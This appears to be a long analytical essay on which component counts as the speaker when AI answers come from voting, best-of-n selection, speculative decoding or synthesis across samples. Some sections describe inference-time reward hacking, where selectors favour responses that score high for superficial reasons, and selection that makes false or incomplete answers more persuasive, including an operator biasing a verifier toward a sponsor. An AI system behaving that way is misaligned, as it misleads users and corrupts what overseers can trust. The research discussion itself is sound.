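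The distribution clearly does well on only one of the five tests, the origin of the content, because the samples come from it. It can't hold an answer back, present one as true or defend one. The belief test is harder to judge, but passing it wouldn't be enough to make the distribution the speaker. A person's diary may show what she believes about a bridge without her asserting it to the stranger who finds the diary.

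### One witness asked many times

When six of ten samples agree, they can seem like six separate speakers. The classic argument for trusting such agreement is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it to argue that democratic decisions are more likely to be correct when there are more voters. The theorem concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and they err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. At $p = 0.6$, the majority is right about 68% of the time with 5 voters, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

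These are the same numbers as in the vote between A and B, but Condorcet's 0.6 is a voter's chance of being right, while the 0.6 for A is the model's chance of saying A, whether or not A is true. If A is false, a majority vote of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

Suppose a woman misread the plaque on the bridge years ago and now usually remembers 1932. Asking her ten times on different days would reduce the effect of her occasional slips and show what she tends to say, but it wouldn't correct the misreading. Ten people who had each been at the opening would be much better evidence, because their mistakes would have different causes. Samples from one model are closer to the woman's ten answers than to the ten people's, since they share the same training and the same prompt.

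Bay and Yearick find that once the model and the question are fixed, the dependence between attempts is near zero, so the result of one run barely helps predict the next. But across questions the attempts succeed and fail together, because what makes one attempt likely to fail makes the others likely to fail too. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters' errors to be independent given the truth, and samples with a common source of error don't meet that condition.

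Suppose every question has two options, the model gives its preferred option with probability 0.6, and that option is right on 70% of questions. A single sample is then right with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. If voters were independent and each right with probability 0.54, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% as voters were added. With samples from the model, it approaches 70%, even though the correlation between the correctness of two samples, taken across questions, is only about 0.03. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, when voters share a cause of error, the chance that the majority among an unlimited number of voters is wrong equals the chance that the shared cause has pushed each voter's accuracy below one half. If it never does, correlation only slows the majority's approach to certainty.

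Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured error correlations for 28 language models that approved or rejected claims, calculations and programs. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to produce the votes, on a scale where 1 means that the same cases always score badly. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples hardly improved on a single sample. Voting can help much more on long reasoning problems, as the 2022 results showed, because there are more ways for runs to make different mistakes.

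Using several different models comes closer to having several witnesses, but not as close as one might hope. Li and Hai found that the correlation between models from different families was still about 0.6. At that correlation, their formula for equally good voters implies that if each is right 80% of the time, even a majority vote among unlimited voters is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter alone.

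Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

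$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

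That explanation seems less likely for exam questions with an official answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The dependence between one model's samples supports treating their votes as evidence of a single source, so six samples for 1932 are not six speakers in agreement. But it also makes "six out of ten runs agree" a poor defence of the claim if the user asks for grounds. On the questions where samples from each of Bahuguna's models agreed most, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

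### Which answers count as the same

Majority voting needs a rule for deciding which samples agree. Wang and colleagues used a program that looked for the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after them. This works well for "The answer is 18", but if a run about the bridge ends with "The answer is 19 May 1932", the same rule extracts only 19.

Different rules for matching answers can produce different results. Suppose the six samples for 1932 consist of three that end in "1932", two in "May 1932" and one in "the spring of 1932". Exact text matching ties "1932" with "1934" at three votes each, while matching by year gives 1932 the win, six to three. If the user needs the month, "May 1932" is a different and better answer than "1932", but it has only two votes.

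Matching answers gets harder as they get longer. Two programs may do the same thing with different variable names, so every sample may get a single vote. That seems to be why voting helped so little with code in the experiments by Arzhantsev and colleagues. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, a vote raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 29.6% to 30.9%, while their method, marginal sharpening, reached 34.9%. Marginal sharpening samples several lines of reasoning and then writes one answer token by token, preferring tokens that are probable after many of them. In practice, this avoids the need to match finished answers, but the result may be a text that none of the original runs would have written.

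Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, keep the samples but replace exact matching with a learned measure of similarity. They attach a few extra tokens to each response and train them so that responses with the same conclusion get similar numerical representations. The system then returns the response most similar to the others. Which conclusions it treats as the same depends on the training examples, which were labelled by a language model. An older method prompts the model itself to pick the most consistent response. Oh and Lee note that the model often picks a response that is more accurate but disagrees with the majority, which replaces the count with a judgement about quality.

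The need for a matching rule undermines the claim that the vote only reveals a fact about the distribution. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and the developer's rule determines which strings count as the same answer. $P(a \mid x)$ sums over all trajectories that end in the same answer, so without that rule, neither the sum nor the answer with the largest total is defined.

For many questions, such as those about years or sums of money, any competent reader would group the answers the same way, and it would be pedantic to call the developer a co-author because a program treats "1,000" and "1000" as equal. The right grouping is less obvious for advice. "You can claim the deposit back" and "You can probably claim the deposit back if you have the receipt" might count as one answer or two, and a system that merges them and returns the first has dropped a condition attached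 to some of the votes. The distribution doesn't determine whether dropping it is acceptable.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Samples that give the same final answer may have nothing else in common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described something similar among people in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory that justifies the decision, and citizens may all want to protect an endangered species, some for its own sake and some for its use to medicine. Sunstein thought this was often good because it lets people settle practical matters without resolving their deepest disagreements.

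Like Sunstein's judges, samples can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, in which case the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of those reasons being sound. But each judge can read a colleague's opinion, decide that the outcome is acceptable despite the reasoning, and put her name to it. The samples have no such contact, so their agreement exists only in the count. A court's judgment can be the court's assertion, even if the judges would explain it differently, because they accepted it as the court's. A plain vote over samples involves no such acceptance.

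The reasoning in the samples can also bear on which answer should win. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 samples per question from a small model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. The more a group's members agreed, the more of its vote it kept, and it passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, ten groups favoured a wrong answer and six the right one, but the right answer won after the transfers. Over 12,032 questions, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. Sakai and colleagues attribute this small gain to the measure of agreement within groups. Still, the same samples gave a different answer once the procedure took account of more than their last lines, so a developer who ignores the reasoning is making a decision.

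A system that explains its answer by printing the reasoning from one winning sample has the same problem. Suppose three of the six runs for 1932 based the date on an opening ceremony, two added four years of building work to a 1928 start, and one confused the bridge with another that opened in 1932. The system prints one of the two texts about the building work.

That text may be a fair answer to "Why think it was 1932?", but it is the wrong answer to "Why did the system tell me 1932?" The system gave that answer because 1932 had the most votes, and 1932 would still have won by five votes to three without the run that produced the text. With a single run, the user can at least suppose, perhaps mistakenly, that the printed reasoning led to the answer. After a vote, a user who finds a flaw in the reasoning may think the answer has lost its support, when most of the votes for it came from runs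 that argued differently. A user who finds the reasoning persuasive may think the system chose the answer because of it.

A label such as "Six of ten runs gave this answer; here is how one of them reached it" would correct the false impression of how the system reached 1932, but there would still be no one vouching for the reasoning. The vote selected a year, and no step in the procedure checked the claims that the building work began in 1928 and took four years. An operator who prints those claims under the answer presents them to the user as grounds for it, even though only two of the ten runs made them.

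## Picking one sample, and the case for the selector as speaker

Unlike a vote, a selector can return an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. Selecting also looks more like making a decision than counting does, since the verifier in the bridge example returned 1934 even though the majority answer was 1932. Both differences make the selector a more natural candidate for the speaker than a program that counts votes.

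The standard method is best-of-n, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

$$\hat{y} = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k} r(x, y_k)$$

The system draws $n$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the prompt $x$, computes a score $r(x, y_k)$ for each, and returns the sample with the highest score. This can make an answer much more or less likely. Suppose a single run gives 1932 with probability 0.6, 1934 with 0.3 and 1929 with 0.1, and the verifier always scores 1934 highest. With ten samples, the chance that none contains 1934 is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. The system therefore returns 1934 about 97% of the time, though a single run gives it only 30% of the time.

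### What the score measures

Developers train a reward model, the most common selector, on pairs of responses, each with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. Training usually assumes that the chance of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A difference of 1 then means that about 73% of comparisons favour $i$, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding 5 to every score leaves these percentages unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that there is any true numerical reward behind such data beyond the ordering of the responses. The scores track approval, which depends partly on correctness and partly on tone,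 length and layout.

Other selectors evaluate the argument. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and the overall score is commonly the lowest step score, so one bad step gives the whole response a low score. For programs and formal proofs, the selector can run tests or a proof checker, in which case the response's style doesn't affect the choice.

The score can also come from the model that wrote the samples. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's probabilities at each token are from being spread evenly over the vocabulary, on the theory that more concentrated probabilities mean more confidence. They give an example in which three reasonable rules produce three different answers from the same six samples. The question is about the price of 16 glasses, and three samples end in 50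 dollars, two in 64 and one in 12.50. A vote returns 50, and choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty returns 12.50. If the most confident sample gets six votes, the next five, and so on down to one, the correct answer, 64, wins with nine votes against six for each of the others.

The selector may even be the user, who picks from several drafts or presses "regenerate" until she gets an answer she likes. If she was hoping for a particular answer, the one she chooses may be her own opinion in the model's words.

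### How many bits a selector adds

One way to compare the selector's contribution with the model's is to measure how far selection moves the distribution of responses. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a single run produces response $y$, and $\pi^{(n)}(y)$ is the probability that best-of-n returns it, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_y \pi^{(n)}(y) \log \frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

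With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. If selection doubled the probability of every response it could return, the divergence would be one bit.

There is a simple formula for best-of-n when no two responses have the same score. Describe each response by $u$, the fraction of single samples that score below it. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of $n$ samples, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of that density is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and since $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ works out at $-1/n$, the divergence is

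$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm here is natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. This gives about 2.6 bits for 16 samples, 4.6 for 64 and 18.5 for a million.

For years researchers treated this formula as exact for language models, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and the selector scores 1 higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all $n$ samples are 0, which has probability $1/2^n$, so the probability of 1 rises from a half towards certainty as $n$ grows. Because that probability can at most double, the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula gives 2.6 bits at 16 samples and keeps growing. The formula counts each extra sample as a new option, but here the extra samples are copies of the same two responses, and choosing between copies changes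 nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof of the bound and shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score.

The formula is nearly right for long trajectories because they hardly ever repeat, but it is too high for final answers, which repeat often. In the bridge example, ten samples give a bound of 2.0 bits for the trajectory, but selection moves the distribution of the year by only about 1.5 bits. Even unlimited samples could not move that distribution by more than $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or 1.7 bits, which is the shift needed to make an answer with probability 0.3 certain.

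By this measure, the selector seems to contribute very little to the text. If each token of a 300-token response resolves one bit of uncertainty on average, the model's random draws determine about 300 bits of the text, and a selector choosing among 16 samples adds fewer than three.

But one bit is enough to decide between yes and no. Suppose a driver asks whether the bridge can take a 30-tonne lorry, and half of the samples say yes. A selector that always returns one of the samples that say yes adds at most one bit about the answer, and that bit settles the driver's whole question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) similarly point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a tiny but well-aimed change in training can alter a model's behaviour substantially while the divergence stays small.

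The measure also doesn't capture approval. If 99% of samples give the same answer, a selector that returns it adds only about 0.01 bits, even if it checked the answer carefully and was ready to return something else. Similarly, an editor who prints a reporter's draft unchanged adds no content, yet the newspaper now stands behind the story. The number of bits is therefore relevant to where the content came from, but it is a poor measure of endorsement, which the case for the selector has to rest on.

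### Is choosing an answer the same as asserting it?

The case for the selector as speaker starts from the premise that to choose a statement and issue it as one's answer is to assert it. The selector chooses a sample and issues it as its answer, so on this argument it asserts the sample's content.

The opening premise is plausible. If a teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and silently holds up the card marked "Canberra" from a pile of city names, the teacher has told the class that the capital is Canberra, even though a printer made the card.

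An anthologist also chooses texts and presents them to readers. If she includes an essay arguing that Shakespeare didn't write his plays, she hasn't claimed that it is right, since she may have picked it for its prose or its influence. The teacher's choice is an assertion because she picks the card as the true answer to a question. What a choice commits someone to depends on the criterion they used, and a reward model that scores approval resembles the anthologist more than the teacher. Still, the user asked a question and receives the sample as the answer. If that makes the sample an assertion, it does so because of how the operator presents it, since the scoring is the same wherever the sample goes.

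The other premise is harder to defend when the selector can't read. A program that returns the longest of ten samples picks one, but nobody would say it presents that sample as true. Real reward models are far more discriminating, but a typical one only scores each response separately. Ordinary code, much like the length program, then returns the sample with the highest score. No single component both evaluates the content and issues the answer.

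Even if we count the selector as the two together, as a person's judgement and voice are two parts of her, relative scores don't amount to a judgement that an answer is true. Best-of-n always returns a sample, so if all ten are false, the user still gets the one with the highest score. Similarly, a judge who has to award first prize to one of ten essays hasn't endorsed the winner's thesis. A system that returns nothing when every score is below some threshold comes closer to endorsement, because any answer it returns has met a standard, though that standard may be one of style.

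The selector with the best claim to be the speaker would be a language model that reads the ten answers, finds that the 1932 samples give the year construction finished, and picks a sample that ends in 1934. It selects for truth and has grounds for its choice. But the chosen sample may base 1934 on a newspaper report of the opening ceremony, which the selector gave no weight. If the user then asks how the system knows, the reason in the text she read will not be the reason the sample was selected.

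### The library of all possible texts

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. A smaller version could hold every possible page of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30. Nearly all the pages would be gibberish, but one would correctly state when the bridge opened and how we know, and many others would give wrong years just as fluently. Suppose a visitor finds the correct page and hands it to the driver.

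Nobody would say that the library told the driver anything. It contains the denial of every sentence in it, so a page's presence there is no evidence that its content is true. The content comes from the search, because the visitor must either have known the answer already or have been able to recognise it, and picking out one page takes as much information as writing it, about 4,900 bits. So a selector can be the source of the content without writing a word, if the supply it chooses from is indiscriminate enough.

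Unlike that supply, a language model's samples are already grammatical and on topic, and in the bridge example they narrow the possible years to three. A selector using best-of-n would need more than $2^{4900}$ samples to contribute the visitor's 4,900 bits. So for the response as a whole, most of the content comes from the model and only a small part from the selector.

The split is more even for the particular claim the user wanted. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model leaves about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the year, and the selector resolves nearly all of it. If the model gave every year of the century equal probability, a verifier with a newspaper archive would be in the visitor's position, at least for the date. The selector's share of a claim therefore depends on the question. It is largest when the model's samples disagree most, which is also when a user has most reason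 to ask where the answer came from.

### When one model proposes and another disposes

Selection can also work on single tokens. Speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced, is a way to run a large model faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens in a row. The large model then computes its own probabilities for all of those positions in a single pass, which takes much less time than writing the tokens one after another. For each proposed token $x$, let $q(x)$ be its probability under the draft model and $p(x)$ its probability under the large one. The system goes through the proposals in order and accepts each with probability

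$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$, the amount by which the large model's probability for $x$ exceeds the probability with which $x$ was proposed.

Suppose the next token is "yes" or "no". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model gives each 0.5. When the draft model proposes "no", the system always accepts it. When it proposes "yes", the system accepts it with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so the probability that "yes" is proposed and accepted is $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. The probability that "yes" is proposed and rejected is the remaining 0.3. The system then always substitutes "no", because "no" is the only token to which the draft model gives less probability than the large model does. The total for "no"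 is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. The output probabilities match the large model's exactly, even though the system accepts the draft model's proposal 70% of the time.

This holds for every draft model, however bad. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) gives the short proof, in which the total probability of rejection always equals the total unmet share, so the replacements fill the gap exactly. What does change with the draft model is which model supplies the word:

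| Draft model's probability of "yes" | "Yes" from the draft model | "Yes" from the large model | Total for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the small model produced every "yes" that users read. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, a model with 97 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) needed only nine passes for a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market. The larger model adds at most one token of its own per pass, so a draft model with 6 million parameters produced at least 29 of the 38.

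It seems wrong to say that the small model said most of that sentence just because it produced those words first. Replacing the draft model changes which model supplies which words, but not how likely any text is, so no amount of reading could reveal the replacement. Similarly, if a man who can't speak after a stroke nods or shakes his head at words a helper suggests, the statement is his even though the helper says nearly every word first.

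The comparison supports giving control more weight than origin, but the large model has less control than the man. He nods because the word is the one he means. The large model gives "yes" and "no" the same probability, and when "yes" comes out, one random draw proposed it and another determined that it was accepted. The large model controls how often each answer appears but favors neither one here. It is in the same position as the output distribution under voting, except that here the match with the distribution is exact.

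Some faster versions give up the guarantee, which lets the small model influence what users read. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from the large model's full distribution. In the example, half of the rejected proposals would then become "yes", raising its probability to 0.65. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes methods that accept any proposed token the large model considers likely enough. Both words pass that test at 0.5, so the output is "yes" 80% of the time, the same as from the small model alone, and the large model only filters out unlikely tokens. One such method scored 0.38 percentage points lower than the large model under the same sampling rule on grade-school word problems, and 6.67 points lower on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. An operator who advertises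 the large model but runs such a version is serving answers that partly reflect the small one.

### Selecting hard on an imperfect score

Best-of-n depends on how well its score measures quality. If the score is imperfect, drawing more samples also gives more chances to find a response whose score is too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

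Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected by the proxy's score and checked the result against the large model's. True quality at first rose with the number of samples and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

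$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. According to the formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the level of a single sample when $d$ is twice as large, which means four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 64 samples, for instance, the whole gain would be gone at about 890,000.

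Random error in the score can't explain the fall. If true quality and random error vary equally, and both follow a bell curve, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. The difference in quality is smaller than the difference in score, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. For quality to fall, the highest-scoring responses must be worse than those with merely good scores.

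*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) explains how this happens. A reward model is reliable on the typical responses it learned from, but as the number of samples grows, the winner is increasingly often an unusual response that scores well for superficial reasons such as formatting. With a small Llama model and a reward model called OASST, accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

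Their remedy is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Where the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, and the system lowers its score. With this change, accuracy on the mathematics problems at 512 samples was 81.1%. On the harder tasks, using the reward score made the results worse, and the best method was to ignore it and pick the most typical response, which gave 22.1%.

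These are small models with a weak selector, and theory suggests that the decline is avoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n degrades once the number of samples is too large, but they also give a method that avoids this decline. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of samples increases, so a developer who can check some answers can look for the best number of samples. One of their methods picks a sample at random, with better odds for higher scores, so it relies less on the top of the ranking.

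Sriraman and Block go further in defence of best-of-n. If the reward model usually agrees with the true ordering of typical pairs, best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples is as good as any method can be. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the returned response to another one. Win rate is the right measure for many purposes, such as choosing between two poems. But if judges prefer confident errors to hedged truths, a method with the best possible win rate can still return false claims about a bridge.

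More selection also can't make up for a poorly informed selector. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the possible gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to spend. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further selection adds nothing useful. Doubling the gain from that point would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion.

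This affects the endorsement argument. A selector's divergence shows how much it changed the output, but Aouad and colleagues' result implies that only part of that change can reflect knowledge of what people prefer, let alone of what is true. A selector that runs a sound proof checker avoids this problem, because any proof that passes is valid. A selector that runs software tests only partly avoids it, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

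### Misleading with honest samples

Suppose ten engineers inspect a dam. Nine report cracks, and one, who honestly missed them, reports none. The owner's press officer publishes the report of no cracks in order to mislead the public. No engineer meant to mislead anyone, so the intent to deceive can lie entirely in the choice between honest texts. An operator who installs a verifier that picks samples favouring a sponsor is in the press officer's position, even though the model wrote each sample without any such aim.

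The case is harder when nobody had that intent. An operator might train a reward model in good faith on users' ratings, but if the users rated confident answers more highly, the system may tend to return confident errors. The reward model gives higher scores to the kinds of answers that persuaded the raters, so the system can return a false sample because it is convincing. This differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, where the error has nothing to do with what people find believable.

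Harmless hoverflies provide a similar case, since their wasp-like stripes persist because birds avoid flies that have them. Biologists call this deception without supposing that the fly intends anything. In that sense, a system can deceive even if no sample was produced in order to deceive. The analogy is limited because approval also correlates with truth to some degree, and a selector that returns a false answer may have had no true one to choose from. One can test for the effect by comparing how often users believe the selector's false answers with how often they believe false samples picked at random. If they believe the selector's more often, selection is making the system's errors more persuasive. If developers then train one model to imitate the selected answers, that model's own samples will have the same tendency.

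The issued answer can mislead even when it is true. Ten samples might all include the correct statement that a medicine relieves headaches, and nine might also include a warning that it is dangerous with alcohol. If the selector returns the tenth because users rate short answers highly, that answer misleads a user who drinks that evening. Someone who checked the sample and its reasoning would find nothing wrong. The fault appears only in comparison with the nine samples the system held back, which normally only the operator can see.

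## Answers written from several samples by a further model call

Unlike a vote or a selector, a synthesizer writes a new text, so the same trajectory composes the answer and delivers it to the user. The final model call is therefore an obvious candidate for the speaker, though how good a candidate depends on what it does with the samples.

### Two ways to build a synthesizer

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes a model that answers questions by searching collections of documents. The system runs the model several times on a question, extracts the final answer from each run, and gives these answers to the same model in a separate call that requests a single final answer. This call doesn't include how the runs reached their answers, but the model can still use the same search tool.

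Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HEAVYSKILL*, pass on more of each sample. Their system, from the Chinese company Meituan, trims the samples to fit the model's input and shuffles them so that their order doesn't bias the result. The prompt presents them as the work of numbered "thinkers". It includes a warning that although an answer most thinkers share is usually right, the correct one may come from very few of them, or from none. The model should first summarise and compare their reasoning, and solve the problem afresh only if it decides they are all wrong. In a version for coding assistants, the instructions also limit the reply to the final answer, so the user isn't told about the thinkers or the comparison.

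Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, instead trained a model to branch in the middle of a run. The model writes normally until it produces a Parallel tag, which pauses the main line of reasoning. It then writes several lines of thought, each between its own Path tags, and summarizes them between Summary tags. The model resumes its main reasoning with all of this text in its context, and may branch again before answering.

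Zheng and colleagues built two versions. In one, the paths are ordinary text, and information can leak from one path into another. In the other, a mask inside the network isolates the paths from each other, but the summary can draw on all of them. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the leaky version averaged 48.9%, the better of two variants of the isolated version averaged 47.1%, and a model with similar training but no branching averaged 45.1%. These results all come from one small model with 4 billion parameters.

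### What synthesis adds to voting

*KARL* offers the most direct evidence that a synthesizer can improve on the answers it is given. On PMBench, a set of 57 questions about a company's internal notes, the final call received five answers. It wrote one that scored higher than all five 23.7% of the time, which a selector could not have done because it can only return one of the answers it receives.

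This is less surprising given how answers are scored. A full answer on PMBench contains about ten separate facts on average, and the score depends on how many of them a response includes. Suppose a question asks which customers complained about a product. One run finds customers A to F and another finds D to I. A combined list of A to I scores higher than either, even though every name on it came from one of the runs. The final call may also have added facts from its own searches, but in tests with ten runs it took only about two steps per question, so it can't have searched much.

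Merging helps less when the answer is a single name. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for the one person or thing that fits several clues, a weighted vote over runs steered by a separate scoring model scored 70.4%, higher than merging did.

Wang and colleagues tested whether synthesis can produce a correct answer when most of the samples are wrong. They took 10,000 problems, drew 16 samples for each from a 7-billion-parameter model, and had the same model write the syntheses. Among problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, synthesis solved over 500 and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where more than half were correct, it gave worse results on about 30 problems. The 500 successes overstate the advantage over voting, because a correct answer with less than half the votes can still win if the wrong answers are split.

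In the main experiments, synthesis beat voting more often than not, but the results varied a lot. With eight samples, GPT-5 Thinking scored 67.0% by vote and 79.5% by synthesis on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B scored 73.3% by vote and 60.8% by synthesis on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition.

Wang and colleagues also claim that synthesis can find correct answers that no sample contained. They wrote four syntheses per problem and compared the share of problems with at least one correct synthesis to the share with at least one correct sample. They report that the share was higher for syntheses in nearly half of the trials. In their results for the four mathematics and science benchmarks, this happens only once, for GPT-OSS-20B with eight samples on HMMT. The share there was 93.3% for syntheses and 90.0% for samples, a difference of one problem out of 30.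 It also happens for two of five models on a set of olympiad problems. These totals could hide other cases, since a synthesizer may solve a problem that every sample got wrong and fail on another that some sample got right. Still, the evidence for the claim is much weaker than the text suggests.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, compared voting with two kinds of synthesis, using the same three runs of Qwen3-14B for all three methods. In ordinary synthesis, the synthesizer reads the text of the runs. In their own method, Parallel-Synthesis, it receives the runs' caches, the numerical results a model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the datasets.

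| Dataset | Vote of three | Synthesis from text | Synthesis from caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 49.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 83.7 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 21.8 | 29.1 | 26.7 |

Liu and colleagues report that Parallel-Synthesis beat voting on eight of nine datasets, but they ran no vote on one of the nine, where each run handled a different part of the task. The count is therefore seven of eight, with MedQA as the exception. The synthesizer that read plain text also beat voting on those seven. Liu and colleagues counted tied votes as wrong, which penalises voting whenever three runs give three different answers.

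These scores show that the synthesizers did something other than count answers, but not what they did. They may have recognised a correct minority answer, combined parts of several answers, or solved the problem in a fresh attempt.

### What developers disclose about commercial systems

Google sells a parallel reasoning mode called Deep Think. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says the model generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". This sounds like synthesis, but the description doesn't specify whether a vote, a selector or a final model call determines the answer. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, writes only that the mode explores several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* names the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't explain how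 the mode combines its attempts. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports that Google has since announced it will discontinue Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* reports that the model can direct several assistants that run in parallel on a different model, Hydrogen. Such assistants may each take a different part of a job, so they are not necessarily making repeated attempts at one question.

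Wang and colleagues are more specific about Meituan's own model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, and about Kimi K2, from another Chinese developer. They say that both systems first sample several trajectories, and that a further call then reads them and writes the final answer. A user of Deep Think can't tell from Google's descriptions whether the answer she received was written in a single trajectory.

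### The last trajectory as speaker

When a final call writes the answer from several samples, the simplest view is that this call asserts the answer and the samples are its sources. If it had read ten web pages instead of ten samples, nobody would ask which page had asserted the answer, because the final call chose what to use from the pages, wrote the answer and presented it to the user. If a chatbot that answers in a single run can assert anything, the final call seems able to as well, and it would be odd if replacing the web pages with samples changed that.

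The view requires that the last call's text go straight to the user. Wang and colleagues generated four syntheses per problem to measure accuracy, but a developer could also take a vote among the four. The question of who is speaking would then arise again about the result of the vote.

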